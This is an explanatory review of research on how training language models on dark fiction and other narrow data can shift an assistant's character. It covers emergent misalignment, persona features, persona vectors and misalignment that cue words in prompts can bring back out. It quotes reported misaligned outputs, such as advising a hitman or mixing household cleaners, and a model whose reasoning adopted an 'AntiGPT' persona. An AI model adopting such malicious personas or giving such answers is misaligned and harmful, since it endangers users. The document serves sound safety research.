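# Training language models on dark but legitimate content without changing their character

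## What dark content teaches a model, and what could go wrong

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from vast amounts of human text. Much of that text is grim, including ghost stories, reports of murder trials, histories of massacres and novels meant to disgust. Readers have good reasons for wanting these. Developers want their models to discuss such material, and to write it on request, without becoming cruel, deceitful or careless about harm in ordinary conversations with users. No known controlled study has trained a model on horror or true crime and then measured the resulting assistant's character, so most of the evidence comes from related material such as abusive forum posts, faulty computer code and role-play.

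### What counts as dark content

Dark content here means lawful text that depicts violence, cruelty, crime or taboo subjects for artistic, historical or informative purposes. A novel in which a woman poisons her husband qualifies, but a working recipe for the poison does not. Neither does a message meant to frighten a real person, even if its style is literary.

In Edgar Allan Poe's horror story "The Tell-Tale Heart" (1843), a man describes how calmly he killed and dismembered an old man whose eye troubled him, and claims that his calm proves he is sane. Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood* (1966), an early classic of true crime, reconstructs the murder of four members of a Kansas family and follows the two killers until their execution. Christopher Browning's history *Ordinary Men* (1992) examines how a battalion of middle-aged German policemen came to shoot thousands of Jews in occupied Poland,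 even though their commander had let men step aside before the first massacre. In Bret Easton Ellis's *American Psycho* (1991), a standard example of transgressive art, a Wall Street banker describes torture as attentively as he describes business cards.

Leaving books like these out of training would weaken a model's reading first, and then its writing. The model could not show a student how Poe's narrator undermines himself, and it would have little to offer a teacher preparing a lesson on Browning's policemen. It would probably also be bad at recognising menace, and so less useful to a moderator trying to tell a threat from a joke.

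The closest measurement of that loss comes from a study of abusive forum posts, which are not dark content in the sense above. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from the message board 4chan to a small model's training text, up to a quarter of the total, while keeping the amount of clean text constant. As the share of 4chan rose, the model became better at detecting toxic language, but its own output, before any further training, also became more toxic. Meta's engineers had suspected both effects in *OPT* (2022), their report on an early openly released model. Novels show the motives and consequences of cruelty in a way that forum posts do not, so we can infer little from the size of these effects about training on Poe. Still, it is hard to see how a model could learn to recognise cruelty from text that contains none.

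Nobody seems to have counted how much dark content a typical training corpus holds. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) by topic and, separately, by format. Crime and law made up 3.1% of the corpus by topic, and creative writing (stories, chapters of novels, poems and lyrics) made up 1.9% by format. Neither figure measures dark content, since creative writing includes love poems and much legal text isn't dark. The shares also depend on how developers filter the corpus for quality. One common filter raised the share of creative writing to 5.4%, while another, which favours educational pages, cut it to 1.3%. Developers may therefore change how much horror fiction a model learns from without intending to.

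### From raw text to an assistant

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model receives the opening of a document and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. The training software compares each prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, usually billions of them, to make the real continuation more likely next time. It repeats this across books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pretraining as the first stage of development and often the one that takes the most data and computing power.

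To predict a plausible continuation of a story, a model needs some representation of what the characters want and know. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue "The Tell-Tale Heart", a model needs a workable representation of a murderer who thinks he is reasonable. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way "personas".

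A model that has only been pretrained doesn't reliably answer questions. Given one, it may write nine more, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers can get answers by formatting the input as a script between a user and an "Assistant" and having the model fill in the Assistant's lines. Fine-tuning makes this reliable. It is further training that adjusts the model's behaviour using a smaller set of examples, often conversations. Some of these contain answers for the model to imitate. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and a scoring system rewards the better ones. The computer scientist Maarten Buyl, in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, puts the difference in scale between pretraining and fine-tuning at "many orders of magnitude".

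This gives rise to the Assistant persona, the character a model portrays by default when it answers a user. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language companion to the longer essay, compares such personas to Hamlet, whose goals and temper we can sensibly discuss although he is not real. On this view, fine-tuning selects and refines a character from roughly the range that pretraining supplied, so a murderer in the pretraining corpus might affect an assistant even if nobody ever asks it about murder. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and Anthropic adds that longer and more intensive post-training may make future systems less like personas.

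### Knowledge, skill, tone and disposition

A model trained on *In Cold Blood* may learn facts, such as that the murders took place in Holcomb, Kansas, in November 1959. It may learn a style, so that it can write a reconstruction of a crime in Capote's unhurried manner when asked. It may also pick up a faintly ominous tone that it then uses by default, even in unrelated writing such as recipes. Or it may acquire a disposition, which is a tendency to do something, such as deceive users or respect their interests, across many situations.

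People who test models for safety usually make a broader distinction. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) separates capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's risk assessment of a coding model, does the same. Knowledge and skill are capabilities, which can go unused until someone asks for them, while tone and disposition are propensities, which appear whether or not anyone asks. A developer can therefore welcome a model's knowledge of murder and its skill at describing one, and still have good reason to monitor its tone and disposition.

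A model does not have to be villainous to play a villain well, but assistants have tended to play villains poorly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a range of models play characters of differing morality and scored how faithfully each model kept to the part. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, and the models often replaced subtle malevolence with plain aggression. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which discourages traits that a good villain needs, such as deceit and manipulation. That explanation is plausible, but they tested finished assistants and did not vary the safety training.

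An unwanted default tone is less serious than a bad disposition, but it is still a fault. Someone who asks how to tell a child about a death in the family does not want gallows humour. Tone can also spread unintentionally from one setting to another. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which ChatGPT began filling its metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Staff traced much of the habit to a reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in replies written without that personality. No dark text was involved, but a menacing voice trained for horror writers might spread in the same way.

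A model's character changes, in the sense that matters most, only when its dispositions change. This is because a model's traits determine how it reacts to new and difficult situations, as Anthropic explained in 2024 when it described how it trains the character of its assistant, Claude. Learning a fact about poison adds only that fact, whereas a disposition to deceive bears on every conversation in which deceit is possible, including those that no developer foresaw. Tone is a poor guide to a model's dispositions. One assistant could discuss murder in the voice of Poe's narrator and never mislead a user, while another could stay cheerful throughout and give financial advice designed to ruin people.

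### One monologue in three places

An invented passage makes the distinction easier to hold on to. A murderer is speaking:

> My brother never locked the back door. I had warned him about it twice. People think it takes rage, but it takes patience and quiet shoes. By morning the house was mine.

The first case is that these lines appear in a crime novel in the pretraining corpus. By learning to predict them, the model learns something about how a cold narrator talks. It also learns to predict the rest of the book, including the brother's widow and the detective. Nothing on the page concerns an AI assistant, so any effect on the Assistant persona is indirect and comes from adding one more murderer to the characters the model can simulate. The effect may still be real, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites evidence that the choice of pretraining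 text greatly affects a system's propensities as well as its capabilities. Stories whose villain is an AI may affect an AI assistant more directly.

Now a novelist asks the assistant for a scene in which a man confesses to killing his brother for the family home. The assistant writes the same four sentences. This time they are in the Assistant's own part of the script, but as the scene the novelist requested.

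In another conversation, a user asks for advice because they and their brother have inherited a house and cannot agree on whether to sell it. The assistant replies with only the monologue, word for word as it appeared in the novelist's scene. Here the lines read as a boast or a suggestion, addressed to a real person with a real brother.

Marks and colleagues suggest that when developers fine-tune a model on a user message *x* and a reply *y*, they should ask what sort of character would say *y* in response to *x*. On the persona account, training makes the Assistant more like that character. A character who writes the monologue for a novelist is probably a helpful and skilled writer. One who sends it to somebody with a property dispute is more likely malicious, or at best making a cruel joke. The reply is the same in both cases, so the difference in what each pair implies about the Assistant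 comes entirely from *x*. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child, where praise for bullying teaches the child to bully, but praise for playing a bully in the school play teaches the child to act.

It also matters whether the monologue is a training example or something the finished assistant writes. If a finished assistant sends it to the user with the house, the reply may be a symptom of a bad disposition that earlier training produced. If developers put the same exchange into the fine-tuning data, it could cause such a disposition. When a finished assistant writes the novelist's scene, the scene is evidence of skill and very little else. If the persona account is right, fine-tuning on the scene should not change the assistant's disposition. The goblins are a reason to check that prediction, at least for tone.

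### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour on unrelated questions after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. The harmful content must itself fall outside the subject of the training examples, and it must reflect a real change in behaviour, because a model that has only lost competence can also give harmful answers.

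*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on insecure computer code could produce malice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Before researchers described this effect in 2025, a developer could reasonably suppose that fine-tuning on murder scenes would, at worst, make a model write too many of them. But insecure code contains no cruelty, and if it could alter an assistant's character, then fiction and history full of cruelty looked like an obvious hazard. The training material doesn't have to be harmful in itself, either. Domingues and colleagues list aesthetic preferences and scatological answers among the innocuous-looking examples that have set off the effect.

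Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning can change a model's character. Betley and colleagues suspect that the cause is the assistant's perceived intent during fine-tuning, and not just the content of the messages. If so, a developer could train on the novelist's scene with little to fear, and the danger would lie in examples like the reply about the house. Some researchers think fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona that the model already contains. In that case, the murderers in the pretraining corpus matter because the model may have learned the persona from them. Others attribute the change to the intent or context that the examples imply, which suggests that framing and labelling could help a good deal. Still others point to properties of the training process itself, in which case carefully labelling a dark text might help less than the developer hopes. Domingues and colleagues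 observe that each explanation rests on a different mixture of models, data and training methods, so nobody has yet been able to test one against another.

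## How training examples change the assistant's character

The insecure-code experiment is relevant to dark content because one version kept the harmful replies and changed only the user's request. Training a model on villains that novelists requested is similar.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already worked as an assistant, on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with code without mentioning security, and the reply contained only code, with a security flaw and no warning about it. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code in the reply also changes the copy's permissions so that anyone on the computer can read, alter or run it. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

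The researchers then gave the model eight open questions unrelated to programming. The questions included what it would do as ruler of the world and how to make a quick buck. In others, the user said they felt bored or had had enough of their husband. GPT-4o served as an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) and rated each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, while a similar judge filtered out incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o gave none. Its answers included hiring a hitman to deal with the husband and, for the bored user, looking through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs. After the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

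These rates come from eight selected questions, so they don't measure how often such a model would harm people in daily use. Betley and colleagues caution that their tests may not predict practical harm. The comparisons with the original model and with three other sets of training data are more informative.

A matched control model was fine-tuned on secure code instead of insecure code. It did not develop similar misalignment, so fine-tuning on programming tasks was not enough to cause it. Another model was trained to stop refusing harmful requests. It complied with them more readily but did not become broadly malicious, whereas the insecure-code model usually still refused explicit requests for harm. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who wants an assistant to refuse fewer grim writing requests, because willingness to comply and malice seem to be separable.

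In a third experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for it, for example for a class. The model learned to produce the same flawed code but did not become broadly misaligned, so the flaws alone could not explain the earlier misalignment. The researchers therefore suspected that perceived intent mattered. A programmer looks hostile or reckless when slipping a flaw into a stranger's code, but helpful when giving a teacher a flawed example.

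A later test weakens this reassuring result. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the educational data when the test questions contained cues from the training requests, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. The stated educational purpose had kept the misalignment out of ordinary conversations but had not removed it. By analogy, an assistant fine-tuned on requested murder scenes might behave well in general but badly once a user mentions a novel. No one has shown this for fiction, but a developer could test for it.

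### Training as evidence about a character

In the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, pretraining leaves a language model with many hypotheses about what the Assistant might be like, some more probable than others. The Assistant might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example then serves as evidence. When developers train a language model to answer a prompt *x* with a reply *y*, Marks and colleagues expect the hypotheses that predicted *y* to become more probable and those that predicted the opposite to become less so.

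We can write this as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let *c* be a character that the Assistant might have. Then

P(*c* | *x*, *y*) = P(*y* | *x*, *c*) × P(*c*) / P(*y* | *x*)

Here P(*c*) is the probability of that character before the training example, and P(*y* | *x*, *c*) is the probability that such a character would answer *x* with *y*. The denominator, P(*y* | *x*), is the average of P(*y* | *x*, *c*) over all possible characters, weighted by P(*c*). The formula assumes that the user's prompt alone gives no information about the Assistant's character.

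Suppose the murderer's monologue about his brother's house is the reply in two training examples. In one, a novelist has asked for the scene. In the other, a user has asked what to do about a house they inherited with their brother. Suppose also that there are only three possible characters. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration, and the chances are for a reply of this sort, because any exact wording would be far less likely.

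| Character | Probability before training | Chance of sending it to the novelist | Probability after the novelist example | Chance of sending it to the heir | Probability after the heir example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 97% | 50% | 97.6% | 0.001% | 20% |
| Cruel joker | 2% | 40% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 40% |
| Malicious | 1% | 40% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 40% |

For the helpful character in the heir's case, we multiply 0.97 by 0.00001 and get 0.0000097. The joker and the malicious character each come to 0.00002. The three products add up to 0.0000497. The helpful character's share of that is about 20%, so a single example has cut its probability from 97% to about 20%. Even the malicious character would send the monologue to an heir only once in 500 conversations, but that is 200 times as often as the helpful one would, and the size of the change depends on that ratio.

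The novelist's example hardly changes anything, and even helps slightly, because all three characters would be fairly likely to write the scene. But this depends on a small difference between invented numbers. Suppose a malicious assistant enjoyed writing villains and wrote the scene 60% of the time, against 50% for the helpful one. One example would raise the probability of malice only from 1% to 1.2%. But after 25 independent examples of the same kind, malice would be about as probable as helpfulness, because each example multiplies the odds of malice against helpfulness by 1.2.

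A developer should ask whether a malicious character would be more likely than a helpful one to give this reply to this request. That matters more than how dark the scene is. A gruesome scene that follows a novelist's brief is probably fine to train on, but a milder one probably isn't if it ends by sneering at the novelist.

Real training does not follow the arithmetic this closely. Exact updating on 6,000 suspicious pieces of code should have made a bad character almost certain, yet GPT-4o misbehaved in only a fifth of its answers. Either each example counts for much less than the formula implies, or the characters that training favoured misbehave only some of the time. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is simply conditioning on evidence. One reason is an experiment in which they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin toss.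 Heads meant that the user would give the Assistant a probability puzzle, and tails meant that the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, the pretrained version of the model typically gave each side about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had apparently influenced what the model wrote for the user. Training on villains raises the opposite worry, that a character's preferences could influence the Assistant, but this experiment did not test that.

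A reader commenting on the essay by Marks and colleagues argued that, in hindsight, the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless or poorly trained, and very few are malicious, so a model that stayed benign after learning to write it would also have seemed to confirm the theory. One of the essay's authors replied that the flaws in this dataset look egregious because they are there for no apparent reason. The reader disagreed, pointing out that programmers often loosen file permissions just to make an error message go away.

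The reader has a point about base rates. If the table had included a careless character with a high prior probability, insecure code would have strengthened that character more than the malicious one. Marks and colleagues cite another experiment, where the opposite result would be harder to explain. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century and put the number of American states at 38. The reader conceded that this example was harder to reverse, but still wanted the theory to make surprising predictions in advance. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment.

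### Looking for characters inside the model

If fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model learned in pretraining, we might expect to find traces of that character inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for them in GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. The team worked at OpenAI and could inspect the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-describes these numbers in terms of a few active "features" from a dictionary of 2.1 million. Researchers can often work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

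Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. All of these datasets caused broad misalignment. The researchers picked out 1,000 features whose activity had increased, strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o, and narrowed them down to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening the most important, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Because the researchers changed the feature directly, this is stronger evidence than a correlation.

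In ordinary text, the toxic persona feature activates most strongly on speech by morally questionable characters. One of its top passages records two Second World War prisoners joking about air attacks. Several of the other nine features concern storytelling, including sarcasm in fan fiction, conflict in fan fiction and first-person narrative.

The feature that best controls misalignment also responds to violent history and dark fiction. A model needs some representation of the prisoners to follow their conversation, just as it needs one of Poe's narrator to follow his story. The trouble starts when the feature is active while the Assistant answers a question about medicine or money. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on bad advice can cause this. A malicious or sarcastic persona makes bad advice more likely, so training can fit the examples by strengthening that persona, which also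 makes its other behaviour more likely.

In some models, the character appears in the written reasoning. When researchers used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, its reasoning sometimes referred to a persona other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

Soligo and colleagues help to explain why a model learns a broad trait when a narrow habit would be enough. They found that a model can learn to misbehave only in the subject of its training data if developers add a mathematical penalty during training. Without that penalty, general misalignment is in effect easier to learn, because it fits the training data better, is less affected by small disturbances, and has more influence on how the model predicts pretraining text.

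Nearly all of these experiments used training data written by other models. Wang and colleagues also tested human-written data, which is more relevant to novels because people write them. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerable functions from real software projects, on poor answers to mathematics questions, and on a set of faulty or rule-breaking questions and answers, with better human-written data for comparison. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but they also gave garbled ones. Among models that remained reasonably coherent, misalignment stayed below 1% for every dataset. Models trained on bad data did only slightly and inconsistently worse than those trained on good data, and the toxic persona feature was not very active.

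These results do not show that human writing is safe. None of the datasets was fiction, and accidental errors are weaker evidence of their authors' intentions than deliberate sabotage is. The garbling also complicates the comparison. When GPT-4o made minimal rewrites of four of the datasets, both the incoherence and the misalignment fell, which suggests that unfamiliar phrasing had disrupted the model. Wang and colleagues do not rule out true emergent misalignment from human text, particularly if the text is more clearly malicious.

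They also found that a small amount of further training appeared to undo most of the damage. About 120 examples of secure code brought the insecure-code model's misalignment down to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice brought it down to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours remained slightly above their original levels after more training. More seriously, Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code could still misbehave when a prompt contained code-related cues, even after training on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. A few hundred wholesome examples may therefore repair an assistant's default character but leave a worse one that certain prompts can still bring out.

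The persona account also implies that such characters exist before anyone trains an assistant. Betley and colleagues found some support for this when they took a model that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned it on insecure code. It too became misaligned, although they had to embed their questions in a programming task to get usable answers.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed the process more directly in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved at many points during pretraining. They had each copy continue descriptions of a person called Alex, who meant to cause harm in one version and did not in the other. They averaged the model's activations for each version and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a persona vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to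 a character trait. Adding the vector to the activations while the model writes should make the trait stronger.

The researchers could extract working vectors for some traits, including evil, after only 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors still affected the finished assistant. Their directions shifted a good deal over the rest of training, and the content of the trait also changed, with sadism becoming a larger part of the evil persona early on. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results, but its evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

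In the test most relevant to fiction, Moskvoretskii and colleagues elicited the evil persona in three ways, deriving one vector from direct descriptions of Alex, another from dialogue and a third from narrated stories. The vector from stories raised evil behaviour by an average of 12.2 points out of 100, close to the 12.8 points for descriptions. It worked on dialogue as well as on narration. The model therefore seems to represent cruel characters in narratives and cruel speakers in conversations in partly the same way.

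Leaving dark fiction out would probably not stop a model from learning what a cruel person is like, since the evil vector appears so early and cruelty is common all over the internet. The study did not test this by removing horror novels and measuring what changed, so it doesn't show which documents the model learned about evil from.

### Distance from the training data

Not everyone thinks characters are the right way to explain emergent misalignment. The alternative starts from Betley and colleagues' own observation that their models behaved worse when a test question looked like the training data. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of misalignment, even in some models that had seemed fine when asked the same questions in plain English.

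Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but gave none when the user was bored on a road trip.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, turned this pattern into a general measurement. They took a model before its harmful fine-tuning and recorded its activations for each prompt in the training set. The average of these gave them a central point, μ. For any new prompt *p*, with activations *a*(*p*), they defined the distance from the training data as

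*d*(*p*) = 1 − cos(*a*(*p*), μ)

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge, so a prompt that closely resembles the training data has a distance near zero. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, gave it 822 prompts from real users, and had an LLM judge score how evil the answers were. They repeated this in 12 settings, using six models and four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

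The farther a prompt was from the training data, the less evil the answer tended to be. The average Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was −0.73, where −1 would mean the two orders were exactly reversed. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the distant prompts were not simply questions that always get harmless answers. The researchers could predict this pattern from the original model, before it had learned any of the bad behaviour.

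The figure probably overstates how well distance predicts any single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the correlation from the layer of the model where it was strongest. In three of the four datasets, prompts close to the training data were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer and could explain part of the correlation. They found no such strong relationship in the insecure code dataset. Distance also did not explain why rephrasing a question, or adding a random token to its end, could greatly change how evil the answer was.

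Li and colleagues next changed the format of the training data but kept its content. For instance, they rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions, so that a false claim about who can donate blood appeared as code. The change of format reduced the resulting misalignment by 52.5% on average. If training simply taught the model that the Assistant is malicious, it isn't obvious why the format should matter this much. A defender of the persona account could reply that bad code is weaker evidence of malice than bad medical advice, because people make more innocent mistakes in code, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

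They also challenged Soligo and colleagues' report that all misaligned models share one internal direction for misalignment. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the direction that came from training on insecure code had almost nothing in common with the one from bad medical advice. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised it to 15.3%. The two models had therefore not learned the same evil character represented in the same way.

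Finally, Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models that had only been told to be evil or shown eight examples of evil answers. They reasoned that if fine-tuning gives a model an evil persona, the model should behave like one that is playing an evil persona. This table gives the correlation between distance and evil for each of the four models they tested.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
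|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | +0.43 |

Li and colleagues conclude that prompted personas show no such trend and that emergent misalignment is therefore something else. The models told to be evil do show almost no trend on average (−0.08), but this is because large effects cancel out. When told to be evil, Olmo showed as strong a pattern as it did after fine-tuning, while Gemma showed a strong pattern in the opposite direction. The comparison covers only four models, but it counts against a simple version of the persona account, in which fine-tuning switches the model to one evil character that behaves the same everywhere.

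Marks and colleagues instead describe a range of possible Assistants, and they expect the context of a conversation to affect which one appears. A model could then behave worse in a conversation about a fishing trip than in one about a road trip, because talk of fish makes the poisoner more probable. This flexibility makes the theory consistent with the distance results, but a theory that allows any context to bring out any character predicts very little. The educational control is also hard for the theory to explain. If a request for insecure code makes the code innocent, training on it should leave no malice for a later mention of education to bring out.

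Distance doesn't fully explain the harm either. Secure and insecure code can answer the same requests, and so lie at the same distance from any question, yet only training on the insecure code made the model malicious. Something about the replies must therefore determine whether there is any harm to spread. The persona account offers an explanation, and distance then helps predict how far the harm will spread.

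### What each account implies for dark fiction

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on several thousand murder scenes, each written at a novelist's request. If the scenes are well written and follow the novelists' instructions, the persona account predicts little change in how the assistant treats people.

Distance alone can't show whether these scenes would do harm, because Li and colleagues studied only datasets that cause misalignment. Any harm should be greatest when users ask for stories and weakest when they ask for something like a spreadsheet formula. It might also affect real questions that read like the opening of a crime novel, such as one about a disputed inheritance or a hated husband. The persona account gives no particular reason to expect more harm on the inheritance question than on other real questions, unless the assistant mistakes it for fiction.

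The two accounts' predictions differ more if the developer trains on dark passages that nobody requested, as in the monologue sent to the heir. The simple persona account predicts bad behaviour in programming and translation as well as in family advice, while the distance account predicts that it will fade as the subject moves away from family advice. The insecure-code results partly support both accounts. Bad behaviour spread from programming to marriage, but it was worse when the questions about marriage looked like programming.

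Whole novels should have a weaker effect on either account. On the persona account, they influence the Assistant only indirectly. On the distance account, the effect should be weaker because a page of prose doesn't look like a user's question, and format alone made a large difference in Li and colleagues' experiments. But they tested only fine-tuning, so applying their result to pretraining is a guess.

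A fairly simple experiment could separate the two accounts. Researchers would fine-tune two copies of the same assistant on the same dark passages. In the first copy's data, users would ask for each passage as fiction. In the second copy's data, the passages would appear as answers to ordinary questions. The researchers would then test both copies on new questions at known distances from each set of training prompts. If behavior depends on the character the data implies, the second copy should behave worse even on questions equally far from both sets. If it depends on distance from the training prompts, the copies should behave alike on those questions, and each should behave worst near its own training prompts.

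No one appears to have run this experiment with fiction. For now, a developer who trains on dark scenes should test the assistant with both ordinary questions and questions that mention novels, characters or scenes. GPT-4.1 seemed harmless after training on the educational data until Dubiński and colleagues added wording from its training requests to the test questions.

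## Whether a dark tone leads to harmful behaviour

Unlike most bleak prose, the training answers in the insecure-code experiment could hurt the people who received them. To find out whether a grim tone alone changes an assistant's behaviour, researchers would have to rewrite harmless training answers in that tone and change nothing else. Nobody seems to have done this with gothic or menacing prose, but one researcher has tried it with swearing, and others have run similar experiments with unpopular tastes and toilet humour.

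### Encyclopaedic answers with swearing

Hunter (2025), an independent researcher, described the swearing experiment in *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*. Hunter had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, explain the topics of randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. Another model was told to rewrite the answers with frequent swearing but keep the facts and advice the same. Two models screened the rewrites and rejected any that insulted the reader, disparaged a group of people or added speculation. Hunter fine-tuned Llama on the roughly 2,000 rewrites that passed both screens, and a second copy on polite originals for comparison.

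Both copies then answered the open questions from the insecure-code experiment. The first copy became crude and less coherent, and was sometimes selfish or politically extreme. When offered a wish, it once asked for a body so it could see the things it had read about. Its plans for ruling the world included a ban on nearly all fossil fuels. Hunter read the 75 answers that an LLM judge had scored as most misaligned and found that only 10 were clearly malicious, while 2 others were selfish but not malicious. The comparison copy produced no malicious answers.

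The overall rate of malice was presumably lower than ten in 75, since those 75 were the worst answers. Even so, ten is more than one would expect from training on rude encyclopaedia entries. In one published answer, the model used its wish to demand that the user track down a woman who had left and report her name and whereabouts, whatever it took. Some hostility may have got through the screening, since Hunter found the rewriting inconsistent. Hunter also did most of the reading alone, with relatives checking ten of the verdicts. But Hunter's description of the result seems fair. The answers fit a person who swears a lot and is sometimes unpleasant, whereas models trained on insecure code tend to sound like theatrical villains.

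The users in this training data asked about ordinary topics and did not ask for swearing. Someone who curses at a stranger while telling them about a museum is probably less considerate than average, so the data implied something mildly bad about the Assistant. Hunter did not test the different case where a user asks for swearing, such as a novelist who wants a foul-mouthed sailor.

A change of style doesn't always have this effect. In a draft follow-up, *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, Hunter lists a model fine-tuned on answers in African American Vernacular English as having stayed aligned. The draft also compares the activation-space directions of six misaligned versions of Llama, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The swearing model's direction scored 0.41 against that of a model trained on malicious code, but −0.24 against that of a model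 trained on bad medical advice. Swearing therefore seems to lead more towards open hostility than towards calmly worded dangerous advice. However, most of these directions come from one training run each, and a commenter on Hunter's earlier note, *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, warned that runs differing only in their random seed can vary a good deal.

### Harmless answers in poor taste

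Models that had become misaligned through other training tended to like unpopular music, art and atmospheres. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) therefore tested whether training a model to express unpopular tastes would make it misaligned. In the training data, a user asks an open question about taste and the assistant names something that most people dislike. Examples picked out by readers of the post include accordion polka remixes and strip malls with fake half-timbering.

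After this training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the insecure-code questions 15.9% of the time. Woodruff also trained a matched control in which the assistant expressed popular tastes in the same contexts and with the same force. This control gave notably fewer misaligned answers, so having opinions was not enough to cause the effect. Forcefulness wasn't necessary, because the effect persisted when the assistant stated its unpopular tastes mildly and explained them at length. Woodruff found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

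Woodruff attributes the effect to the tastes being unpopular. But misaligned models had already expressed some of the tastes on the starting list, and Claude Sonnet 4 then added more. The list may therefore lean towards things a malicious character would like, and a random list of unpopular tastes might have a smaller effect.

In an afternoon's work for *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a very small OpenAI model, on 200 correct and harmless answers with a scatological theme, such as that a farmer might spread manure to improve a crop. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers. The fine-tuned model occasionally gave harmful answers, including one that encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products, which can release poisonous gas. A control model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions gave harmful answers less often. Owain Evans,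 one of the researchers behind the insecure-code paper, pointed out in the comments that fine-tuning on benign data can produce 1–2% misalignment on the evaluation questions, so a small effect means little without a control.

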